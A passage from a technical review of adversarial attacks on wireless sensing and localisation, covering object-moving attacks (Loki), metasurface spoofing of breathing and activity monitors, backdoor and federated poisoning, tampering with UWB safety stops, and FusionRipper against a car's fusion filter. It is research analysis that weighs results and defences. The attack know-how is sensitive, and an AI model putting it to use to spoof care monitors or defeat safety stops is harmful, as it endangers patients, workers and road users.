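The first version allows a fairer comparison because it used both untargeted and targeted attacks on every dataset. Untargeted attacks succeeded in 61.3 per cent of cases on NTU-HAR (activities) and 57.4 per cent on NTU-HID (identity). Targeted attacks succeeded in 47.6 and 33.8 per cent respectively. Comparing untargeted attacks on activities with targeted attacks on identity would give a gap of 27.5 points, but the gap is about 4 points when both attacks are untargeted. Identification may still be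 somewhat harder to attack, but the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks could explain most of its apparent resistance.

### Does the benchmark give an upper bound?

The upper limit that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes claim, discussed earlier, applies at best to perturbations of a given size. Their largest perturbation has a tenth of the CSI's power, or 32 per cent of its amplitude. GRAW's preamble changes were about twice that amplitude in the live test, and because they multiply the channel, they keep about the same relative size at the model's input.

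The constrained results are even less useful as a bound, because a router that writes its own preamble doesn't have to keep the perturbation as smooth as the constraints require. It can set each subcarrier separately and change the values from packet to packet.

The size of the reduction is also uncertain. In the paper's first version, the strictest constraints cut the success of universal perturbations to below 1 per cent on both activity datasets, and the researchers wrote that making the attacks physically realistic almost entirely neutralised them. The revised figures given earlier, 30.3 and 20.5 per cent, leave a substantial risk.

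The datasets are cut into samples that each contain one complete activity. A sensor in a home runs continuously, and an attacker could try for hours until one movement goes unrecognised. A success rate per sample doesn't measure how likely the attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts. But a continuous sensor could also use several overlapping windows before it decides, which might correct a single error.

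### Sabotage or protection

For somebody who relies on a Wi-Fi sensor, interference with it is sabotage. A care service may not learn that a resident has fallen, and a monitor may miss a change in breathing. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the weakness of activity recognition as a severe safety hazard. With GRAW, a classifier almost stopped recognising falls, the activity that matters most for an alarm. Using GRAW for sabotage would require control of the router's radio hardware. An attacker without that control would have to transmit over the router's preamble, as WiIntruder does, and account for the channel between the attacker and the receiver.

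The same interference can protect people who never agreed to be sensed. Wi-Fi signals pass through people who carry no device and have no way to refuse. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues point to research in which Wi-Fi measurements revealed unwanted details such as movements and keystrokes. A resident who cannot switch off sensing in somebody else's device can still change the signal without the owner's cooperation.

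The case for protection is reasonable, but low accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. A classifier that labelled every "sit" as "stand" and every "stand" as "sit" would have zero accuracy on those two activities, yet an observer who noticed the swap could correct every label. In one test, GRAW also hid falls but left running fairly recognisable, although a resident might prefer to have falls detected and running hidden.

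An observer may also be able to get around GRAW easily by using the ratio between the channels to two receiving antennas. As with FooLoc, the alteration cancels in this ratio, apart from the effects of noise, so a classifier given the ratio would still detect movement. None of the tested classifiers is listed as using such a ratio. The observer could also measure packets from another transmitter, which the router cannot alter.

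The hardest case is a home with both wanted and unwanted sensors, because every device that listens to the router's single preamble measures the same altered channel. An earlier system, PhyCloak, hid movements from outsiders while letting one chosen sensor keep working, but it needed a dedicated relay next to that sensor. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues leave the problem to future work and recommend switching GRAW on only when necessary. The router has no reliable way to tell when that is, because recognition runs entirely inside the other device.

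## Moved objects, reflecting surfaces and poisoned training data

All the attacks described so far send a manipulated signal while the model is in use. An attacker can instead change the room the signal crosses, so that the receiver correctly measures a channel that differs from the one the model learned. The attacker can also tamper with the training data before the model is in use.

### Two sensitive regions

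In *Loki*, Han, Huang and colleagues mislead a localisation system by moving one ordinary object in the room, such as a vase, at most 10 centimetres. Such a small movement can matter because the channel is particularly sensitive to objects in two regions.

The first consists of the Fresnel zones around the direct path. If a transmitter is at $T$, a receiver at $R$ and an object at $P$, the object's reflection travels further than the direct signal. Fresnel zones divide the room according to this extra distance, and the outer edge of zone $n$ contains all points where

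$$|TP| + |PR| - |TR| = n\,\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The edge of each zone is an ellipse with the two radios at its foci. Moving an object outwards by one zone lengthens its reflected path by half a wavelength, so a reflection that strengthened the direct signal now weakens it. For example, suppose two radios are 4 metres apart and an object is half a metre to the side of the midpoint. Moving the object another 6 centimetres outwards lengthens the reflected path by 3 centimetres, which is half a wavelength at 5 gigahertz.

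The second is the forward scattering region, close to the line between the radios. An object there blocks part of the direct signal and bends part of it towards the receiver. The direct signal is usually the strongest, so a small movement into or out of its path can change the whole measurement.

### How Loki chooses the new position

The attacker first builds a digital copy of the room, including its furniture, materials and radios. A ray tracer follows simulated rays from the transmitter as they reflect, scatter and bend around edges, then adds up those that reach the receiver. This gives the CSI for any position of the object.

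Let $p_0$ be the object's original position and $p$ its new one, $R(p)$ the simulated CSI, $F$ the localisation model and $y$ the device's true position. Loki looks for

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[L\big(F(\tau(R(p))),\,y\big)\Big] - \lambda\, U(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p-p_0\|\le 10\text{ cm}.$$

The term $U$ keeps the object from overlapping walls or other furniture. The average over $\tau$ covers random variations in geometry, materials and hardware, much as RAFA averages over phases and delays. Han and colleagues use five variations and at most 20 steps.

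A simulated ray either hits the object or misses it, so paths appear and disappear abruptly as the object moves. Loki replaces this yes-or-no test with a smooth transition between 0 and 1 to get usable gradients, as Liu and colleagues did for preprocessing.

The random variations strongly affect the median error, which was 3.89 metres with all of them and 1.89 metres without the variation in materials. It is unclear how much the geometry varied, because Han and colleagues mention a fraction of a wavelength in one place and up to two wavelengths in another. At 5 gigahertz, two wavelengths are 12 centimetres, which is further than the object may move.

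### Loki's results in four rooms

Han and colleagues attacked four localisation networks, including DLoc, in four real rooms with commercial Wi-Fi access points. They chose 100 device positions at random and assumed that the attacker knew each network's weights. An attack counted as successful if it moved the estimated position by more than a threshold that depended on the room.

| Room | Size (m) | Median shift, all networks (m) | Threshold for success (m) |
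|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room | 3.53 × 2.85 | More than 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Corridor | 31.14 × 2.65 | More than 2.15 | 2.0 |
| Classroom | 9.46 × 7.80 | More than 3.13 | 2.5 |
| Laboratory | 10.79 × 5.59 | More than 3.62 | 2.5 |

On average, 84.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Larger objects had more effect, but an object of 0.2 cubic metres, the volume of a cube with 58-centimetre sides, was enough to cause shifts of nearly 3 metres.

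The paper calls these shifts localisation errors, but measures them from the network's original estimate, not from the device's true position. If an estimate moves from 1 metre left of the device to 1 metre right of it, the shift is 2 metres but the error is still 1 metre. The shifts therefore aren't directly comparable with the 0.71 metres that RAFA added to DLoc's error.

The shifts are surprisingly large. Two points chosen at random in the meeting room are on average about 1.7 metres apart, so moving one object by 10 centimetres displaced the estimate further than replacing it with a random guess typically would. If ordinary movements had a similar effect, these systems would hardly work in a room where people move chairs. Han and colleagues found that random placement within 20 centimetres was much less effective than Loki, but they give no median for it, so it is unclear how much of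 the effect comes from the optimisation and how much from a localiser that cannot cope with any change in the room.

The main test also favours the attacker because it optimises the object's position for one known device position. A phone or robot usually moves, so a single placement has to work along its whole route. In a tracking test on DLoc, moving one object caused a median error of 1.2 metres, and moving four caused 4.3 metres. The 1.2-metre result is more relevant to an attacker who wants to mislead a moving robot by shifting a single object.

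Adding transmitters reduced the effect, probably because one object rarely lies in a sensitive region for all of them. The average shift across the four networks fell from 3.57 metres to 2.96 metres with one extra transmitter and to 2.52 metres with two.

### Unknown models and imperfect room models

For the black-box test, Han and colleagues trained a surrogate, used it to choose a new position for the object, moved the object there, and gave the newly measured CSI to the target network. A convolutional surrogate caused average shifts of 2.13 to 2.51 metres on the three targets with a similar design, and more than 60 per cent of attacks succeeded. On the fourth target, which also contains a recurrent network, the average shift was 1.87 metres and the success rate was 44 per cent. A surrogate with a recurrent part raised that average to more than 2.5 metres.

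An attacker therefore doesn't need the target model's weights but does need a good model of the room. Leaving books and backpacks out of the room model made almost no difference. Missing or extra chairs and computers reduced the median shift by about 0.66 metres, and errors involving sofas or bookshelves reduced it by about 1.16 metres.

To build the room model, the attacker needs the positions and orientations of the radios and the room's layout, which can come from floor plans, photographs or a laser scan. The attacker also has to collect CSI in the room to calibrate the materials in the model. All of this is possible in a public building, but preparing the attack takes much more work than moving a vase.

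### Shielding an access point

In Phy-Adv, which Wang, Tao and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker instead puts shields made of common materials around the access points to alter their received signal strength. This has much the same effect as reducing an access point's transmit power, the attack described earlier. Phy-Adv targets networks that locate a device from signal strength alone.

Han and colleagues criticise Phy-Adv as conspicuous, because access points don't normally have shields around them. The objection is fair for an access point on an open wall, but less so for one hidden above a suspended ceiling. They also report that Loki outperformed Phy-Adv, but all four of their target networks take CSI as input, and Phy-Adv was not designed to attack CSI-based networks.

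### Reflecting surfaces

A reconfigurable reflecting surface, or metasurface, is a flat panel of small reflectors whose behaviour a computer can change. Engineers want to use such panels to steer signals into areas with poor coverage. In the simplest design, each element either reflects the signal unchanged or reverses its phase. If $G_l$ is the channel from the transmitter to the receiver by way of element $l$, the total channel is

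$$H = H_{\text{static}} + H_{\text{event}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} r_l\, G_l, \qquad r_l \in \{+1,-1\},$$

where $H_{\text{static}}$ covers the fixed paths and $H_{\text{event}}$ the reflections from a moving person. For example, two elements that contribute 0.10 and 0.05 can add 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 or −0.15 to the channel.

The surface only reflects the genuine signal, so the attacker does not need to synchronise a second transmitter. As with FooLoc, the pilot and the data change in the same way, and the receiver can usually still decode the packet.

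The disadvantage is that the signal weakens both on its way to the surface and after reflecting off it. The reflection's amplitude is roughly proportional to $1/(d_1 d_2)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the surface to the two radios. On a 3-metre link, a surface 20 centimetres from one radio adds about four times the amplitude of one halfway between them. The approximation is crude at this short distance, but it explains why attackers put the surface close to a radio.

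An early attack, RISiren, switches a reflecting surface between two states to imitate the ripple frequencies of a moving person. If the switching repeats 20 times a second, it produces the same 20-hertz ripple in the channel as the walker in the previous section. A classifier that uses only a spectrogram may classify this as a moving person, although the raw channel jumps between two levels, which a moving body would not cause. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (Staat, Paar and Kumar, 2025) shows that a defender can remove the effect of such spoofing with a second surface.

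### Replaying a recorded movement

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) reproduce the channel recorded during a real event, such as somebody walking. For each moment of the recording, the attacker finds a surface setting that recreates the channel. Playing these settings in order makes an empty room look occupied.

Their surface measures 36 by 25 centimetres and has 256 elements, so there are $2^{256}$ possible settings. They train a neural network to predict the channel for any setting, then use its gradients to search for the setting that comes closest to the target. Training the network from scratch required 30,000 measurements, which takes 65 minutes at the lab's 0.13 seconds per measurement. After a small change in the antennas' positions, retraining required fewer than 1,000 new measurements, which takes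 about two minutes.

In the lab test, the surface was 20 centimetres from the transmitting antennas, and the transmitting and receiving arrays were 1 to 1.5 metres apart. When the surface had to reproduce only one frequency on one antenna pair, the normalised mean squared error was about −37 decibels, close to the −41 decibels between repeated measurements of an unchanged channel. In an example of clapping that covered all 16 antenna pairs and 160 megahertz of bandwidth, the error was −26.7 decibels. Extra antennas and bandwidth make the attack harder because a single surface setting has to match more values at once.

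Kortz and colleagues also attacked breathing monitors with ordinary Wi-Fi devices. Wi-Fi devices send each other unencrypted, compressed channel reports for beamforming, and some monitors estimate breathing from these reports. An attacker can overhear the reports and use them to adjust the reflecting surface. The researchers recorded a person breathing 10 times a minute and replayed the pattern to three published estimators, which returned 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute.

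The result comes from one recording at one rate, and breathing is a simple periodic signal. It is still serious for a care service, because a monitor could show normal breathing from an empty bed. The surface needs an otherwise still room, but a person who has stopped breathing is also nearly motionless, so the attack might hide such an emergency, though nobody has tested this.

In the activity tests, the attacker had no direct measurement of the victim's channel. In one version, the attacker used an eavesdropping antenna at the mirror-image position of the victim's antenna, and in the other, a replica of the setup in a different room. The classifier distinguished five activities, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. It recognised 92 per cent of the victim's genuine recordings. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's signals the label the attacker intended.

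| Source of channel knowledge | Attacker's genuine recordings (%) | Replayed by the surface (%) | Replayed in scrambled order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping antenna | 90.7 | 58.0 | 19.3 |
| Replica in another room | 46.7 | 34.0 | 20.7 |

Most of the difference between the two versions existed before the surface had any effect. The classifier recognised fewer than half of the genuine movements recorded in the replica, so even a perfect copy of those recordings would have failed more than half the time. A classifier that worked better in new rooms would be more useful, but probably also easier to deceive in this way.

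These attacks don't depend on a weakness in a neural network. If a reflecting surface reproduces the radio channel that a walking person would produce, a classical method should also detect a walking person.

Attackers can also use surfaces against radar-like sensing at higher frequencies. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes MetaWave, which uses cheap passive tags against millimetre-wave sensors. Across 20 environments, its attack accuracy was 97 per cent for range, 96 per cent for angle and 91 per cent for speed. According to the survey, however, such results often depend on tags designed for the scene and on knowledge of the victim's radar.

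### Poisoned fingerprints and backdoors

Poisoning changes what the model learns. In fingerprint localisation, an attacker can attach the wrong position to a genuine training measurement or alter the measurement and keep the position. Either way, the model's errors can persist after the attacker has left.

A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker adds a pattern $t$, the trigger, to a small share of the training measurements and labels them all with the same false position $q$. Training then minimises

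$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(x_j+t),\,q\big).$$

If the attack works, the model is accurate on ordinary measurements and returns $q$ when the trigger is present, so a test on clean data would not reveal the problem.

Zhao, Wang and Mao tested backdoor attacks digitally on simulated channels in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization* (GLOBECOM 2023). Their localisation network takes as input an image of signal strength by angle and delay. One trigger raises the value of a single corner pixel, and the other adds faint random noise to every pixel. They poisoned 0.5, 1 or 10 per cent of the data.

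For an indoor conference room, the root-mean-square error was about 0.95 without an attack and about 20 with the pixel trigger. If the trigger was strong, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the training data was enough. With the weakest trigger, set to the smallest value in the images, the attack worked only when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned.

The 20-metre error is larger than any distance within the 10-by-11-metre room because Zhao and colleagues chose the coordinates (0, 0) as the false position, at least 27 metres from every simulated device. A model that always returned (0, 0) would have an error of 20.1 metres, averaged over the two coordinates, so the triggered model had learned the false answer almost perfectly. The size of the error, however, reflects only the researchers' choice of target. Software could easily reject a position outside the building, so a careful attacker would choose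 one inside.

The clean model was also weak, with an error of 0.95. Its devices all lay in a strip of 1.2 by 5.5 metres. If they were spread evenly, always guessing the centre would give an error of about 1.15 by the same measure, which is only slightly worse. In some of the noise experiments, the model's error on clean inputs was lower, at best 0.41.

The noise trigger worked with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, but the faintest indoor version raised the error to 19.67 on clean inputs as well. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how hard the trigger is to perceive, but that seems unlikely to be the full explanation. A model trained on squared error that couldn't distinguish poisoned from clean inputs would move its answers only about 1 per cent of the way towards the false position, or roughly 30 centimetres. The network may instead have failed to train and returned values near zero for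 every input, which would look like a successful attack when the target is (0, 0). The outdoor tests don't have this ambiguity because they used a different target, and one noise trigger there raised the error from 17.6 to 164.2.

No one transmitted either trigger. A bright pixel corresponds to extra signal arriving from one direction with one delay, which a transmitter in the right place might imitate. The noise trigger may be less practical, since a receiver's own noise could activate it for everyone and expose the attack.

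### False updates from users' phones

Some localisation systems use federated learning to keep updating their model after installation. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own measurements and sends the new weights to a server, which combines them into a shared model. The measurements stay on the phone, which protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting them.

In *SAFELOC*, Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha (2024) study malicious phones in such a system. They recorded Wi-Fi signal strengths with six phone models in five buildings, at points 1 metre apart. In most of their tests, one of the six phones was malicious. It either attached false positions to its measurements or altered the measurements with gradient methods. They call altering the measurements a "backdoor" attack, but it uses no trigger and is meant to make the shared model worse in general.

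In two earlier systems, false positions multiplied the mean error by 3.5 and 3.9 respectively, and altered measurements multiplied it by 6.5 and 3.25. These tests changed recorded data digitally and did not manipulate any radio signals.

SAFELOC has two defences. The first is an autoencoder, which compresses each measurement and reconstructs it. If the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a threshold, the phone treats the measurement as suspicious and uses the reconstruction instead. The second runs on the server, which compares each weight $w$ from a phone with the shared model's weight $w_0$ and multiplies the phone's weight by

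$$s = \frac{1}{1+|w-w_0|}.$$

If the shared weight is 0.5, the factor is 0.91 for a phone's weight of 0.6 and 0.33 for a weight of 2.5. Large changes count for less, but an attacker who makes many small changes loses little influence. The published formula then adds the scaled weight to the shared weight, which would double every weight if a phone sent back an unchanged model. The working software presumably averages the weights in some way.

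With these defences, the mean error stayed stable when the malicious phone altered its measurements, but rose to 4.38 metres under the strongest attack with false positions. SAFELOC's mean error was 1.2 to 2.11 times lower than that of five other systems for false positions, and 1.33 to 5.9 times lower for altered measurements. The error also remained stable when Singampalli and colleagues increased the system to 24 phones, 12 of them malicious. SAFELOC can tolerate this many malicious phones because the server compares each update with its existing model rather than with the majority, but that model must be sound at the start.

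A more basic weakness of the autoencoder check is that it runs on the phone. An attacker who controls the phone could skip it and send any weights, leaving only the server's check. *A Trustworthy AIoT-enabled Localization System via Federated Learning and Blockchain* (2024) proposes validating updates before they enter the shared model, which doesn't rely on the sender's honesty in the same way.

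### What access each attack needs

| Attack | Access in advance | Access when the model is used | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loki | The room, its layout and CSI from it | None after moving the object | Over the air, with a real object |
| Phy-Adv | The access points | None after fitting the shields | Physical shields |
| Kortz and colleagues, breathing | A recording of the event and overheard channel reports | A surface near the radios | Over the air |
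| Zhao and colleagues | The training data | A way to add the trigger | Digital |
| Singampalli and colleagues | A participating phone | None | Digital, on recorded measurements |

As tested, all of these attacks need more than radio access. Loki, Phy-Adv and the reflecting surfaces require somebody to enter the building, but not access to the victim's software. They can also change many CSI values greatly, so a guarantee that covers only small perturbations would not apply. The poisoning attacks require access to the training data or the update process, and the backdoor requires access again later to activate the trigger.

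Federated localisation could let an outsider poison the model by radio. In the system that Singampalli and colleagues describe, a phone labels new measurements with the position the model predicts. If somebody changed an access point's signal while honest phones were collecting data, the phones could attach wrong positions to real measurements and send the resulting updates to the server. SAFELOC's check on the phone would be more useful here, because an honest phone would run it. None of these studies tested such an attack.

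## From wrong positions and channels to failing robots and links

An error in a model's output does physical harm only if a machine acts on it. Liu and colleagues name robotic navigation as an application that RAFA would disrupt through DLoc, but they did not test a robot. They showed that RAFA changes position estimates computed from recordings, and several components lie between such an estimate and a robot's wheels.

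Liu and colleagues argue that the added 71 centimetres matter because some safety-critical applications, such as autonomous driving, are sensitive to errors of only 10 centimetres. Even without an attack, DLoc's median error was about ten times that, so such an application couldn't have relied on DLoc alone.

### From the radio measurement to the wheels

Suppose a warehouse robot gets its coordinates from radio measurements through a neural network like DLoc. A filter combines these coordinates with wheel odometry, which calculates distance and direction from how far each wheel has turned. Odometry is accurate over a few metres, but its errors accumulate. Radio positions are noisier but don't drift.

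A planner then chooses a path from the estimated position to the goal. The controller repeatedly compares the estimate with the path and steers to remove any difference. A separate safety system, often a laser scanner or a bumper, cuts power to the motors when something is too close.

The controller keeps the robot's estimated position on the path, so an error in the estimate moves the robot off the path by the same distance in the opposite direction. For example, a robot 60 centimetres wide in the middle of a 2-metre aisle has 70 centimetres of space on each side. If the estimate is 70 centimetres too far left, the controller steers right until the robot reaches the shelves.

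A working scanner would stop the robot before it touched them, so the attack would block an aisle but injure nobody. The scanner offers less protection against hazards outside its field of view. A scanner that scans horizontally at ankle height can miss the edge of a loading dock, and a robot that avoids the edge using only its map depends on its estimated position.

Radio positions matter most when a robot has no other estimate of its location. *WiROS* (2023), a Wi-Fi sensing toolbox for robots, proposes using existing access points for the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which somebody has carried the robot to an unknown place. The robot then has no recent estimate to compare with the radio position, so a false radio position is harder to recognise.

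### What a filter removes and what it lets through

A worked illustration shows why averaging protects against noise but not against a steady error. The numbers are chosen for the example and don't describe a tested robot. Along one direction, let $\hat x_t$ be the estimated position after update $t$, $u_t$ the movement measured by odometry and $z_t$ the radio position. The filter computes

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_{t-1} + u_t + K\big(z_t - \hat x_{t-1} - u_t\big).$$

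The bracketed term is the innovation, the measurement minus the prediction. The gain $K$ sets how much of the innovation the filter adds to the prediction. With $K=0.1$, a radio position 1 metre ahead of the prediction moves the estimate 10 centimetres forward.

If odometry is exact and the radio position has an error $n_t$, the estimate's error $e_t$ follows

$$e_t = (1-K)\,e_{t-1} + K\,n_t .$$

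Suppose the radio errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The variance of the estimate's error settles at $K/(2-K)$ times the input variance. For $K=0.1$ this factor is 0.053, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.23 metres.

Now add a constant bias of 0.7 metres to every radio position. The average error after $t$ updates is

$$0.7\,\big(1-0.9^t\big)\ \text{metres}.$$

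The resulting error is 7 centimetres after one update, 46 centimetres after ten and 63 centimetres, or 90 per cent of the bias, after 22. At ten updates a second, that takes just over two seconds. The error eventually approaches the full 0.7 metres. A smaller gain would delay the bias without removing it.

Many filters also have an innovation gate, which rejects a measurement if its difference from the prediction (the innovation) is too large. In this example, the innovation normally has a standard deviation of about 1.03 metres, which combines the radio noise and the small error in the estimate. When the bias starts, it shifts the average innovation by about 0.7 standard deviations. A gate set at three standard deviations would reject roughly 1 in 100 biased measurements, compared with 1 in 370 ordinary ones.

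The bias also becomes harder to detect as the filter absorbs it. After 22 updates, the prediction is wrong by 63 centimetres, nearly the same error as in the measurements, so the average innovation (the difference between measurement and prediction) is only 7 centimetres.

A real attack's error would vary with position, and RAFA's 71 centimetres is an increase in the median error, not a fixed offset in one direction. Filtering could make the error much smaller. If the error swung smoothly between 0.7 metres left and 0.7 metres right every 20 updates, the filter in this example would reduce the swing to 0.22 metres. Random phases between packets could also scatter the errors around one spot, which the filter would partly average out.

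The error after filtering could also be larger than 0.7 metres. If a robot waits at a badly affected spot, the filtered position has time to drift towards the false one, and the local error may be well above the median. Many filters also estimate heading, and a false sideways shift can change that estimate as if the robot had turned. A heading error of 5 degrees causes a sideways error of 87 centimetres over the next 10 metres of odometry.

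### Experiments with robots and drones

Only a closed-loop test, in which the machine acts on the false position and its movement changes the next measurement, could show which of these effects dominates. A targeted search found no such test published by October 2026 for a robot that steers by a learned radio localiser, though it may have missed one. The closest evidence comes from related technologies.

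*On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2026) describes an attack on a drone that finds its position from the sound of its own rotors. Microphones on the drone record the sound and its echoes, and a neural network estimates the drone's position in two dimensions. The attacker uses one loudspeaker to play a repeating sound optimised to work wherever the drone is. As in RAFA, the perturbation has to travel through a room and work on inputs the attacker can't see.

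The test was simulated with learned models of room acoustics, and the attacker knew the network's weights. With positions scaled from 0 to 1, the strongest attack raised the mean error from just under 5 per cent to 37.4 per cent. In a square room, always guessing the centre would miss by an average of 38 per cent of the room's side, so the attacked network had lost nearly all useful information. Some targeted attacks made it report the attacker's chosen position from almost anywhere in the room. The study includes no flight under attack, so it gives no collision rate.

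*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) used a real mobile robot and a real drone outdoors. Both found their position by matching camera images against a reference set of 500. The researchers inserted perturbations digitally once a second during navigation and did not manipulate the light that reached the camera. Localisation errors grew on six routes.

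Ultra-wideband (UWB) ranging is closer to Wi-Fi localisation. It measures distance from the travel time of very short radio pulses and can be accurate to centimetres. *Resilient Path Planning of UAVs against Covert Attacks on UWB Sensors* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2021) studies a drone that uses UWB distances to check its satellite-derived position. The attacker falsifies the satellite-derived position and the drone's control inputs, but not the UWB signal.

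The attack exploits the fact that one distance doesn't determine a position. If $b$ is the location of the UWB base station, $p_n$ the planned position and $p$ the real one, the UWB sensor notices nothing as long as

$$\|p-b\| = \|p_n-b\|$$

throughout the flight. For example, with the station at the origin, a drone at (3, 0, 4) metres and one at (0, 3, 4) are both 5 metres away, although they are 4.2 metres apart. The attacker can therefore guide the drone across the surface of a sphere around the station. Two stations still leave some freedom. Three on the ground that don't lie on one line remove it for a drone above them, because the three distances then fix its position.

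He and colleagues demonstrated the threat in simulations and an indoor drone experiment. Their attacker must control the drone's commands, which is far more than radio access. The result still matters for radio-guided robots because two sensors can agree even when the position is wrong.

*Exploiting Redundancy for UWB Anomaly Detection in Infrastructure-Free Multi-Robot Relative Localization* (2023) examined whether real Turtlebot robots could detect false distances generated by other robots in the group. It did not examine whether any robot would crash.

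### When the safety stop depends on a position

The warehouse robot's laser scanner works without knowing where the robot is. Some safety systems instead use radio positions to decide when to stop a machine. *Redefining Industrial Safety and Efficiency with Ultra Wideband Technology*, by Qorvo, describes a system in which workers and robots wear UWB tags, and nearby robots slow down or stop when a worker enters a restricted zone. Qorvo makes UWB chips, and its account shows how companies want to use the technology but does not show how safe it is under attack.

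In *UWB Real Time Locating Systems*, Palanca, Cremona and Gordon tested what happens when such a system gets a tag's position wrong. Fixed receivers called anchors record when a tag's pulse arrives and send the times to a server, which calculates the position from the differences. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one arrival time changes a distance by 3 metres. The researchers altered these times on the network between the anchors and the server, leaving the UWB signal itself unchanged.

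In their laboratory demonstration, an industrial controller stopped an electric motor when a tag entered a zone around it and restarted the motor when the tag left. The researchers could stop the motor at will by making the tag appear to be inside the zone, and could restart it while the tag was nearby by making the tag appear to be outside. The system gave no warning, because the false movements imitated the tag's usual ones.

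The restart depended on a rule the researchers had programmed into the controller. A machine that someone has to reset by hand would have stayed off. But a manual reset doesn't help if the false position keeps the machine from stopping in the first place, for example when a worker walks up to a running machine and the server still places their tag elsewhere.

Nozomi Networks' *UWB RTLS Vulnerability Confirmed in Ubisense Dimension4 3D Tracking System* reports the same weakness in a third manufacturer's product, after the two in the original study. All these attacks require access to the local network. They show that a false position can defeat a position-based safety stop, but not that an outsider could create that position by radio.

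*Trustworthiness for an Ultra-Wideband Localization Service* (2024) warns in its threat analysis that one malfunctioning anchor in a warehouse might cause robots to collide with people, but it does not test such a collision.

### FusionRipper: how an attack can take over a fusion filter

The most detailed evidence on errors passing through a filter comes from satellite positioning in cars. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) attacked the localisation software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The software combines positions from satellites (once a second) and lidar (five times a second) with readings from an inertial sensor (200 times a second). Lidar scans the surroundings with a laser and finds the car's position by matching the scan to a detailed map. The software's published error is only 5.4 centimetres.

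Apollo uses a Kalman filter, which recalculates its gain as its confidence changes. For a single coordinate, the gain is

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the variance the filter assigns to its own prediction and $R$ the variance it assigns to the measurement. If both are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the measurement. If the prediction's variance becomes nine times the measurement's, the estimate moves 90 per cent of the way. The gate compares the squared innovation with the variance expected for it:

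$$\frac{(z-\hat x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841 .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the predicted position. If a measurement exceeds this limit, which corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, the filter discards it or gives it less weight.

Shen and colleagues first searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in 10-second windows of a recorded drive. In 76 per cent of the windows, even the best attack couldn't move the position estimate by 90 centimetres, roughly the distance needed to leave a local road. The gate limited the shift from the first false position to about 6 centimetres, and five lidar positions corrected most of that shift before the next false satellite position arrived.

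In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. These errors occurred when the filter assigned high uncertainty to its own state or to the lidar, and so gave more weight to the false satellite positions. Once the false positions had moved the estimate far enough, the correct lidar positions failed the gate and the filter stopped using them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It never occurred in synthetic data without sensor noise, where the largest error was 7.6 centimetres.

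In their attack, FusionRipper, an attacker follows the car and waits for such a period, keeping the false offset constant until the car drifts noticeably within its lane and then increasing the offset. In trace-driven tests on six recordings, at least 97 per cent of attacks lasting up to two minutes moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3 per cent moved it far enough to put the car in the opposite lane. The success rates for random false positions were only 3.7 and 0.2 per cent respectively on the one recording where the researchers tried them.

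The high success rates were achieved with the settings that worked best on each recording, which an attacker wouldn't know beforehand. With settings chosen from other recordings, the average rates were 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the opposite lane.

Two less accurate filters, both designed for general robotics, performed much worse. Their ordinary errors were between 1.2 and 1.9 metres, and random false positions pushed them past the off-road limit in more than 95 per cent of attempts. An indoor robot whose radio positions are accurate to about a metre may behave more like these filters than like Apollo, although good odometry would help.

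Shen and colleagues then added Apollo's controller, which steers the car, to the trace-driven test, and the success rates fell only slightly, to 97.0 and 93.9 per cent. They also ran the complete driving software in a simulator, in one scenario where the attack sent the car to the left and one where it sent the car to the right, and the car hit a road barrier or a traffic sign. They didn't attack a real car because of the cost and the laws against satellite spoofing.

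FusionRipper's attacker chooses the direction and size of every false position, but RAFA has no such control over DLoc because its optimisation accepts an error in any direction. An attacker who can't keep pushing the estimate in the same direction would find it much harder to exploit a take-over. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, also identifies precision as an obstacle to attacks that corrupt only satellite positioning in a fused system.

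A system that fuses several sensors can also recover after an attack. In *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), an attack on lidar matching added errors of 0.28 and later 0.5 metres, even though the vehicle had satellite and inertial sensors. After the vehicle left the affected area, satellite positions gradually brought its trajectory back to normal.

### Slower links and late commands

A manipulated channel can also affect a remotely controlled machine. The RAFA study estimated that a demanding multi-user link would lose about 27 per cent of its data rate. Whether an operator would notice depends on the link's spare capacity.

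Suppose a robot sends video at 8 megabits per second over a link that carries 10. A 27 per cent loss cuts the link's capacity to 7.3, so the queue grows by 0.7 megabits each second. After ten seconds, the picture is almost a second late, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is about 1.4 metres ahead of where the operator sees it. On a link that originally carried 20 megabits per second, the same percentage loss would cause no queue.

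Video software can reduce picture quality to avoid such a delay, and a robot can stop itself when commands arrive too late, so the usual result would be a poor picture or an interrupted task. Liu and colleagues say that latency-critical uses such as online meetings would suffer, but they didn't measure delay or control a machine over the attacked link.

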